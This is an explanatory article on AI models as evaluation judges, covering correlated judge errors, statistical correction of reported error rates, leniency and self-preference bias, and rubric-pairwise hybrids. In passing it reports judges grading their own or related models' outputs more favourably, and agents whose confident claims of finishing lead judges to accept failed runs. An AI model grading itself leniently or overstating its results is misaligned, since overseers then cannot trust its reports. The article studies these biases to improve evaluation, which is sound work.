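If judges make different mistakes, a second judge can catch what the first one misses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts, grading the same responses against the same criteria. The responses came from seven benchmarks with human ratings.

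The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and far cheaper, but the two kinds of judge tended to make mistakes on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 rating-scale mistakes about which each decision model was most confident and checked what the language models had answered.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts with the same wrong answer | Expected if mistakes were independent |
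|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures are so high because they allow for shared habits. If a language model often gives a 3 to responses that people rated 4, it will sometimes repeat a decision model's 3 by coincidence. The repeats beyond the expected figures have to come from something about the particular response. For Jev, the repeat rate stayed at 95–97% when the language models reasoned for longer, when they read the whole rubric at once, and when they were replaced with more expensive models from the same companies.

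Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. Among responses rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which would lead every judge to make the same mistakes. Most of the scales measured qualities such as fluency or helpfulness, so the study is only indirect evidence about missed factual errors. When the Decider was confident but wrong on yes/no criteria for medical answers, the language models gave the same answer 44% of the time, compared with an expected 25%.

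Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three strong judges overlapped much less, though still more than independent mistakes would have, since these judges were wrong on only about 7% of the reports and 13% of the coding records. Strong judges with clear criteria seem to differ more in their mistakes, which makes a second opinion more useful in such cases.

### Why a panel of judges adds little

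Take three judges that each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, a majority of them catches

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2\approx 90\%$$

If they all miss the same 20%, the majority catches 80%, and the other two judges were a waste of money.

Most panels are somewhere in between. If the mistakes of any two judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the average of $k$ votes varies as much as the average of

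$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven companies. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The first five already provided 2.0, and with this correlation no panel, however large, could exceed 2.6.

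The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best judge on 71.8%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, although independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

Judges from different companies still made similar mistakes. In fact, the three pairs with the most similar mistakes each combined judges from two companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the mistakes slightly more alike. In pairwise comparison on RewardBench, the nine judges were again worth only about two independent votes.

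These judges are now old. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared errors are probably debatable. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that no jury of their judges was significantly more accurate than its best member. Letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to a language model saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with a confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight.

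A panel protects against choosing a bad judge. Kohli could identify the best judge only because the answers were known, and the panel beat the worst judge by nearly 8 points. Two or three judges give most of that protection. In Lin's study, average agreement was the same for panels of two and six judges, and larger panels only reduced the risk of an unlucky choice.

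## How judge bias distorts measured error rates

A judge's mistakes change the error rate it reports. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 responses are flawed. A judge with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 catches 21 of the 30 flawed responses and wrongly flags 7 of the 70 sound ones. It therefore reports an error rate of 28%. A more lenient judge, with a hit rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, reports about 16% for the same responses. A developer who switched from the first judge to the second would see the reported error rate fall by about 40%, even though the model hadn't changed.

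The first judge's 28% is close to the true error rate only because its nine misses and seven false alarms nearly cancel out. If 5% of the responses were flawed, the same judge would report an error rate of 13%.

### Correcting the reported rate

If $\pi$ is the true share of flawed responses, a judge with hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$ reports

$$R=\pi H+(1-\pi)F$$

Subtracting $F$ from both sides gives $R-F=\pi(H-F)$, so

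$$\pi=\frac{R-F}{H-F}$$

For the two judges above, the formula gives (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.30 and (0.164 − 0.02) / 0.48 = 0.30. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

The correction becomes unstable when $H-F$ is small. Suppose a sample of human labels puts the first judge's false-alarm rate at 0.12 instead of 0.10. The corrected error rate falls only from 30% to about 28%. But for a weak judge with a hit rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, the same two-point mistake lowers the corrected rate from 30% to 22%. If $H$ and $F$ are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information about the error rate.

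### What a small human-labelled sample can support

In practice, $H$ and $F$ are estimates from responses that people have labelled. If people label $n_1$ flawed and $n_0$ sound responses, and the judge then gives verdicts on $M$ others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(H-F)^2}\left[\frac{R(1-R)}{M}+\frac{\pi^2H(1-H)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2F(1-F)}{n_0}\right]$$

Only the first term shrinks as the judge gives more verdicts. The other two depend on the human labels, so no amount of automated judging can remove that uncertainty, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

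Suppose people label 100 responses, of which 30 are flawed, and the judge gives 1,000 verdicts.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Reported error rate | Corrected error rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 28% | 30% ± 12 points |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 16% | 30% ± 13 points |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 26% | 30% ± 44 points |

Even unlimited verdicts would narrow the first judge's margin only from 12.5 points to 11.6. If the 100 labelled responses are a random sample, counting the flawed ones gives a margin of 9 points without a judge, so for a single model this correction can give a wider margin than ignoring the judge.

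A method called PPI++ avoids this problem by starting from the human count. It then adjusts that count according to how much the judge's reported rate on all the responses differs from its rate on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\pi=\text{human rate}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all}-\text{judge's rate on labelled})$$

The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. In the example with the first judge, PPI++ would give a margin of about 7 points. However, PPI++ needs human labels for each new model. The Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse one set of labels for many models, but only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them.

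With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For films, there were only three human-labelled examples of titles missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. (The labelling form also displayed the judge's verdict, which could pull people towards agreeing with it and make the judge look better than it was.)

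Pairwise win rates need correction too. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the usual 90% confidence intervals around a judge's raw win rates never contained the true value when the judge's bias was large. Intervals from PPI++ and two similar methods contained it about 90% of the time.

### Lenient judges

Many judges are lenient enough to distort measured error rates substantially. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs in which AI agents used a computer to carry out a task. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges read one run at a time, without a rubric, and decided whether it had succeeded. *OSReward* also identified 284 hard runs, most of which the human labellers had disagreed on.

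The true failure rate was 57%. The last column shows the failure rate each judge would report for the full set, calculated from its hit and false-alarm rates.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate, hard runs | False-alarm rate, hard runs | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.2% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.2% | 19.1% | 64.6% | 52.3% | 58% |
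| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 45.5% | 9.3% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 3.2% | 17.2% | 9.3% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 46.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 26% |

The reported failure rate for the same runs ranges from 26% to 58%, depending on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate is closest to the true rate, but only because its misses and false alarms cancel out.

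On the hard runs, the two Qwen judges accepted nearly everything. Their hit and false-alarm rates differ by less than half a percentage point, which is too close for a correction to work. Rates measured on ordinary responses also can't be used to correct results on a harder set. GPT-4o's hit rate fell from 69% on ordinary responses to 17% on the harder set, so a correction based on the 69% would miss most of the failures.

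Across all the judges, there were about three times as many accepted failures as rejected successes, though a little of this gap arose because failures were somewhat more common than successes. Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the agent's own account of its work. When they removed the agent's written thoughts and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, while changing the screenshots altered only 5–7%. An agent's confident claim to have finished can therefore lead a judge to accept a failed run even when the judge has evidence of the failure.

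*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found even stronger leniency in a test of feedback on school programming. Fourteen models, all now old, wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid without a rubric. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also wrongly rejected the most valid feedback, 16.2%.

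Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that caught just 25% of the invalid feedback and wrongly flagged 4% of the valid feedback would still be right 91% of the time. Google warns of this problem in its guidance on auditing AI judges, as described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, which limited how much even this rule could catch.

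### Self-preference in rubric grading

A judge that is lenient toward all models lowers their reported error rates but may not change their ranking. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models, lowers the rate for some models more than others.

In April 2026, Pombal and colleagues published the first study of self-preference in rubric grading. Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families wrote responses and then graded one another's, one yes/no criterion at a time.

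A judge may score its own responses highly because they are good or because it is biased. To separate the two, the researchers looked only at criteria that a response had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. They divided this miss rate for the judge's own responses by its average miss rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both.

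On two of the three benchmarks, a program could check the criteria. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 hidden tests from LiveCodeBench's programming problems into criteria. The table gives the LiveCodeBench results for six of the judges, with miss rates converted to hit rates.

| Judge | Hit rate, own failures | Hit rate, unrelated models' failures | Ratio of miss rates |
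|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62% | 98% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 97% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 83% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 42% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 49% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 92% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high partly because it missed hardly any of the other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio looks harmless, yet its hit rate was 20 points lower on its own code. The difference between the hit rates is what changes a reported error rate. (Qwen 3 235B seems fair and accurate here, but only 65% of its verdicts were right overall, so it must also have rejected a lot of working code.)

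A strong model's failures may simply be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was then between 5 and 12, depending on the other model, which is much less than 20 but still large. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and one reason may be more obvious than the other.

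The rest may not be favouritism either. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it the same way when judging the code. This would affect the hit rate as favouritism does, but hiding the author's name or telling the judge to be impartial wouldn't help.

On IFEval, the bias was much weaker. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. GPT-5 had failed just 32 instructions, too few to draw firm conclusions about it.

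No program can check the medical criteria of the third benchmark, HealthBench, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the ground truth. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 compared with how it scored the other models, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama judges showed no self-preference. The vote may have hidden some of the bias because it included a model from each family. When the researchers recalculated the vote without the judge's own family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

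Self-preference was strongest on HealthBench criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health. When a judge graded its own response, the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict were multiplied by a factor about 6.5 times as large for communication criteria as for criteria without a theme. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about 1.1 to 38. Self-preference was also stronger on criteria that describe faults, which matter most for error detection, but the extra increase in the odds was only 8%.

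Using a panel of judges helped only partly. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of the largest judge from each family cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2 and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. Four of the panel's five judges were unrelated to GPT-5, so the remaining 4.2 suggests that GPT-5's failures really were harder to spot. On IFEval, all of the panel's reductions could have been due to chance.

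When Claude Sonnet reasoned more, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its bias ratio also rose, from 1.0 to about 1.6.

### Self-preference in pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison cancels out general leniency, but not leniency towards one of the two responses. Pombal and colleagues ran nine open models on IFEval in both formats, with the same criteria, and found significantly more self-preference in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading. They suggest that a judge may recognise its own response more easily next to another model's. Single scoring with the criteria showed about as much bias as rubric grading, so the second response probably causes the extra bias.

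Pairwise studies have had trouble separating bias from quality. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families made 9,312 pairwise judgements, none of them on a judge's own responses. A simple measure of bias is how much more a judge supports responses from its own family than responses from others. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none. But Qwen also wrote the best responses and Yi the worst, and the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with response quality.

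Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much the Qwen judge and the other judges supported the same Qwen responses, so that only the judge differed. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points, and the average across the four families was 6.7 points. The true effect may be larger, because more than half the verdicts reversed when the responses swapped places, and the study counted those as ties, which hides any preference in them.

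A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, rather than because the answer is its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's answer with an equally wrong one from another model and asking again. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33.5%, which was 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. Gemma 2 9B, for example, still favoured its own inferior responses to everyday requests by 22.9 points over equally inferior ones from other models.

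These numbers can't be compared directly with the ratios for rubric grading, because a bias of 6.7 points is a change in how often a family's responses win, while a ratio of 1.3 compares miss rates on failed criteria. The IFEval experiment is the best evidence that pairwise comparison is worse, because it used the same measure for both formats. However, it covered only open models and only criteria that a program can check.

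Adding criteria to a comparison also doesn't seem to remove judges' bias toward their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each judge then used a rubric to rank all eight answers, including its own, without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. When the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions again without the rubric, the difference was 1.26 places. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer lowered the bias by less than a tenth of a place.

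The same study shows that raw scores can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, so it seems to underrate them. Yet it ranked those answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did. Presumably it gives low scores to all answers, but less so to its own. Because Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished checking the answers with doctors, their study measures disagreement with other judges, some of which may be legitimate.

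There is also evidence against a general self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges gave rubric scores to selections made by models. No significant self-preference remained on any dimension once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and for two judges that barely distinguished good from bad. But individual judges varied a lot, so an average near zero can hide some that favour their own selections and others that do the opposite.

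A judge's size doesn't reliably predict its self-preference either. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models in pairwise comparison, but GPT-5 had the most extreme ratio in rubric grading of code. Evaluators therefore have to measure the bias for each judge and task.

### When the bias differs between the models compared

In a hypothetical example, a judge grades two models, one of which is from its own family, and 30% of each model's responses are flawed. The judge's false-alarm rate is 0.1 for both models, but its hit rate is 0.5 for the model from its own family and 0.7 for the other.

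| | Judge's relative | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 30% | 30% |
| Reported error rate | 22% | 28% |
| After one shared correction | 24% | 36% |
| After separate corrections | 30% | 30% |

The shared correction uses the average hit rate, 0.6, for both models. It not only fails to remove the gap but doubles it, from 6 points to 12, because it divides both reported rates by $H-F=0.5$. For two equally flawed models $A$ and $B$, the false gap after a shared correction is

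$$\frac{\pi(H_B-H_A)+(1-\pi)(F_B-F_A)}{H-F}$$

A weaker judge makes the denominator smaller, which makes the false gap larger. Grading more responses makes the estimate of the false gap more precise but does not shrink the gap.

Correcting each model's error rate separately removes the gap, but it requires human labels for each model. With 100 labelled responses and 1,000 verdicts per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 23 points, too wide to show which of two similar models makes fewer errors.

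Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared correction reversed the true ranking of two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, marked individual answers right or wrong, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, and the entire 95% interval had Gemma behind.

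Separate corrections gave a difference near zero, but the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true lead.

The judge's value of $H-F$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so Fiedler recommends reporting this figure separately for each model. Mistral Large is related to neither model, so self-preference can't explain the difference, and using an unrelated judge doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A judge from the Gemma family, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern. An earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), likewise found that Gemma 2B was too generous to some models and much too harsh on others when judging answers to trivia questions.

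Assuming that each judge has the same hit and false-alarm rates for every writer sometimes works. Jain and colleagues used this assumption to estimate the judges' rates together with the error rates of all the feedback writers. With human labels for five writers, the estimate for the sixth was within 1.2 points of the truth, compared with 2.8 points for the best voting rule. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Each writer was also a judge, so self-preference could have biased the estimates, but only one of the 14 judges of each writer's feedback was the writer itself.

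## Combining rubrics with pairwise comparison

A statistical correction can fix a reported error rate, but it can't identify which responses are flawed. That requires better judgements, which combining rubrics with pairwise comparison might provide. A rubric supplies the fixed standard that pairwise comparison lacks, but it often gives tied scores to close responses that pairwise comparison can separate.

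The simplest way to combine the two is to show the judge a rubric along with both responses, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In RubricBench, human-written criteria made judges far better at picking the right response. *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests judges of web development, found that a rubric clearly worked better than a plain rating scale when judges scored one response at a time, but made little difference when they compared two. The RubricBench pairs were deliberately hard, so good criteria could help more.

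Other methods collect the two kinds of judgement separately and merge them, or use comparisons to write a better rubric.

### Putting comparisons on a fixed scale

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise comparisons to rank documents and a rubric to set the scale of their scores. The task was search relevance, not error detection, and the judge assessed about 150 documents for each query. Pairwise comparisons alone can rank the documents for one query, but their scores can't be compared across queries, because the best of 150 useless documents can score as highly as the best of 150 excellent ones.

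The method has three steps:

1. The judge reads ten documents at a time and scores each from −5 to +5. Schmidt and colleagues keep only the differences between these scores, turn them into preferences and fit a Bradley-Terry model. (Strictly, this compares lists rather than pairs.)
2. The judge answers five yes/no questions of rising strictness about each document, against an absolute standard.
3. A statistical model stretches and shifts each query's tournament scores to fit the yes/no answers.

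The third step uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of answers, and puts both on one scale. Examiners can then compare students who sat different tests, as long as the tests shared some questions. Here the documents are the test-takers and the criteria are the questions. A document with ability $\theta$ passes criterion $c$ with probability

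$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_c(\theta-\beta_c)}}$$

The difficulty $\beta_c$ is the ability at which a document has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination $\gamma_c$ determines how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. The table gives the values for one collection of 649 queries, and its last column gives the chance of passing for a document with an ability of 0.

| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of passing at ability 0 |
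|---|---|---|---|
| Its topic relates to the query | −2.57 | 1.17 | 95% |
| It has specific, useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 89% |
| It discusses the particular thing in the query | −0.25 | 0.94 | 56% |
| It answers the question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 | 30% |
| It treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 6% |

A document's ability is its tournament score $t$, adjusted by a stretch $\tau$ and a shift $\alpha$ that all the documents for that query share:

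$$\theta=\tau t+\alpha$$

Suppose the best documents for two queries both have a tournament score of 3. Documents for the first query pass many criteria and those for the second pass few, so the model fits shifts of −2 and −6, with a stretch of 1 for both. This gives the two best documents abilities of 1 and −3. The first has a 58% chance of answering its question directly, and the second has a 1% chance.

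To test the scores, 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing the scores or the existing labels. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The rubric's content mattered, because simply standardising the scores within each query made them agree less with the annotators than the raw scores did. Calibrated scores ranked a useful document above one that wasn't useful 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' own labels.

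The comparisons also helped order documents that the rubric alone had tied. The tournament put these pairs in the same order as human graders in 66–68% of cases, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The full procedure took many judge calls, 316 per query, but comparing every pair of 150 documents would take 11,175.

### Why this rubric can't overrule the comparison

Schmidt and colleagues prove that calibration never changes the order of the documents for a query, because the yes/no answers affect only the stretch and the shift, which apply equally to every document.

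This is a serious weakness for error detection. Suppose the tournament ranks the response with 14 °C above the one with 4 °C because the first sounds more confident. Even if the rubric has a criterion for the right temperature and the judge applies it correctly, both scores move together and the faulty 14 °C response stays first. An evaluator could avoid this by removing responses that fail a critical criterion before ranking the rest.

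The model also gives each document a single ability, so it predicts that a document that passes a hard criterion will pass the easy ones. That is reasonable for relevance, but a medical answer can be thorough and clear and still give the wrong dose. Schmidt and colleagues suggest separate abilities for qualities such as correctness and safety, but they haven't tested this.

Their results provide little evidence about factual errors. The annotators had to take each text at face value, so a document that stated the wrong temperature could still get full marks. The annotators' questions were also designed to resemble the rubric, which probably helped the scores agree with their answers.

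### Turning differences into new criteria

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to extend the rubric for rewarding a model during training. A response earns a higher reward if it meets more criteria, but a fixed rubric can't cover everything a model will learn to do, including ways to earn points without giving a better answer.

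For each prompt, eight responses from the current model are paired with eight from an earlier version. o3-mini reads each pair, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the responses on the old and new criteria together.

Comparing two responses could expose an error that the first rubric omitted. If the ice rubric has no criterion about temperature, the responses with 4 °C and 14 °C get the same score. When o3-mini compares them, it could find that they differ only in this figure and add the criterion "Says that water is densest at about 4 °C". The judge could then mark down any later response that says 14 °C, even when it reads that response alone, whereas an ordinary pairwise verdict applies only to the two responses compared.

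But o3-mini has to identify the right figure, or it may reward the wrong one. The same risk appears in an example from the paper, where the prompt is how to test for carbon dioxide and the rubric gives points for saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and Rezaei and colleagues present this as a desirable feature missing from the rubric. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that statement would reward a mistake.

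The new criteria can also be too general to help much. For a chemical synthesis task, the human-written rubric deducts 10 points for an impossible molecular structure and 8 for forming a six-membered ring from too few carbon atoms. The criteria from comparisons with the starting model reward a plausible reaction pathway, safety advice and a purification plan, but they don't list any particular mistake.

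Rezaei and colleagues measured how well Qwen 2.5 7B performed on AlpacaEval, GPQA and GSM8K after training on each kind of rubric. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares the model's responses to everyday requests with those of a reference model. GPQA and GSM8K are science and mathematics questions with known answers.

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | GPQA correct | GSM8K correct |
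|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% | 79.9% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 78.3% |
| Plus criteria from pairs with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% | 80.0% |
| Plus criteria from pairs with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 80.5% |

Pairs gave better results than single responses in every column, which suggests that a second response helps in finding criteria. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after adjustment for length. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA is about four questions out of 198. More importantly for error detection, Rezaei and colleagues didn't plant errors or count how many the new criteria caught. Training can improve responses even if the rubric still misses many of the model's mistakes.

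### Evidence from spreadsheets

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring error detection. It builds a rubric for a spreadsheet task by comparing attempted solutions. In the paper's illustration, one attempt adds up each row with a live formula and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. Both would get full marks under a rubric that checks only the totals, but the difference between them points to a missing criterion.

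The same judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied every rubric to spreadsheets made by three strong models. With the RubricCraft rubrics, it passed 29.5% of 312 wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% when it used simpler rubrics that a model had written from only the task and the original file. Of the 190 spreadsheets accepted by an automatic checker, the judge failed none with the RubricCraft rubrics and 2.6% with the simpler ones.

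It is unclear how much of this came from comparing attempts. The main RubricCraft rubrics used attempts by just one model, and the rubric writer also saw how the reference solution differed from the original file. The simpler rubrics were written without either. Repairing the rubrics after a single attempt made no difference to the grading, so most of the effect probably came from the reference solution and the more detailed instructions for writing the rubric.

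Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried repairing rubrics based on attempts by all three models, and this changed 29 of 259 rubrics. AI reviewers checked 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. Some repairs made a rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made.

Other methods rely on human preferences to decide which criteria to keep. *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) have a model write criteria from a preferred and a rejected response, then keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred one. If people preferred the response with the false claim, this check keeps a rubric that favours it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) writes a new rubric for each pair from the differences between the responses, without using preferences, then compares the responses criterion by criterion. *C2* (2026) trains the judge to label each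 rubric as helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. This could limit the harm from a bad criterion, but it doesn't add missing criteria.

### Shared errors and uncovered errors

These combinations have particular difficulty detecting errors that no criterion covers and errors that both responses contain. Nobody seems to have tested the combined methods on both kinds, but their designs show which errors each method could detect. The table assumes that the judge recognises the error whenever the method gives it a reason to look.

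| Method | One response wrong, no criterion for it | Both wrong, a criterion for it | Both wrong, no criterion for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | Misses it | Lowers both scores | Misses it |
| Pairwise comparison | Prefers the sound response | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rubric-Calibrated Preferences | Ranks the sound response higher | Lowers both scores | Misses it |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Can add a criterion | Lowers both scores | Misses it |

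The combinations do well in the first two columns, where each single method has a gap. The first column matters in practice because even careful rubrics don't cover every error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted errors in medical answers and found that HealthBench's rubrics didn't reliably distinguish answers with wrong dosages from the originals.

The last column is harder to fix, because several of these methods exclude shared errors by design. Rezaei and colleagues tell o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the responses and not on its own knowledge. If both responses wrongly give 14 °C, o3-mini has no difference to report and isn't allowed to supply the correct figure. The instructions in *SibylSense* (2026) are to avoid criteria that both responses satisfy, and those in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) are to exclude criteria that apply equally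 to all responses. Such criteria are useless for ranking, but they may be needed to reject every response.

*QUBRIC* (2026) carries a greater risk because its prompt tells the rubric writer that content common to both responses is probably essential and should become a critical criterion. If both responses wrongly give 14 °C, the rubric could require that figure, and a judge would then mark down a response that correctly gives 4 °C.

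Using more models makes shared errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 4 of 198 questions. On one of these, they all calculated 2,500 revolutions when the correct answer was 3,536, because they set up the problem the same way. Two responses will share errors more often than four, particularly if the same model wrote both.

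To find a shared error, the judge needs information from outside the pair, such as a source, a reference answer or a criterion written by someone who knows the subject. One option is to compare every response with a fixed example of known quality, called an anchor. Both 14 °C responses could then lose to an anchor that gives 4 °C. Nagl proposes anchored comparisons in which the judge gives a reason for each criterion, but notes they are untested.

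## How to design a fair comparison

JudgmentBench changed both the rubric and the number of responses at once. In FOCUS, Khan and colleagues ran all four combinations but gave single-scoring judges a "rubric" and pairwise judges a set of "rules", so the wording of the criteria changed along with the format. Avoiding both problems takes careful preparation but no new techniques.

Suppose a developer wants to know which method finds more errors in answers to science questions, such as the one about ice.

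### Four methods, one set of pairs

The same judge, with the same settings, evaluates the same pairs of responses in four ways. This table gives invented figures for how often the judge ranks a sound response above a flawed one.

| | One response at a time | Two responses together |
|---|---|---|
| **No criteria** | 62% | 74% |
| **Criteria** | 73% | 78% |

Testing only rubric grading (73%) and plain pairwise comparison (74%) would show almost no difference between them. With all four results, the developer can see that criteria and a second response both help, and that their benefits partly overlap. The second response adds 12 points without criteria but only 5 with them.

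The effect of a rubric depends on the setting, including where the faults occur. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents with and without a rubric, using detailed or overall judging. Rubrics helped every judge find faults in the agents' final output, by as much as 33.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with detailed judging. They had mixed effects on finding faults in the steps leading up to that output.

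The single-scoring and pairwise prompts should differ as little as possible. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) used nearly the same prompt for both, except that the single-scoring version had to define a scale, so that scores from separate calls would be comparable, and discourage the judge from giving nearly everything a 5, 6 or 7.

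The criteria should have the same wording in both formats, and the judge should combine them in the same way. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave a judge 80 AI responses that people had found faithful to their sources. The judge passed 41% of them when a response had to meet every item on a checklist of ten yes/no criteria, but 75% when it read the same criteria as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict. If the single-response method used the checklist and the pairwise method used the overall verdict, this gap would look like an effect of showing the judge a second response.

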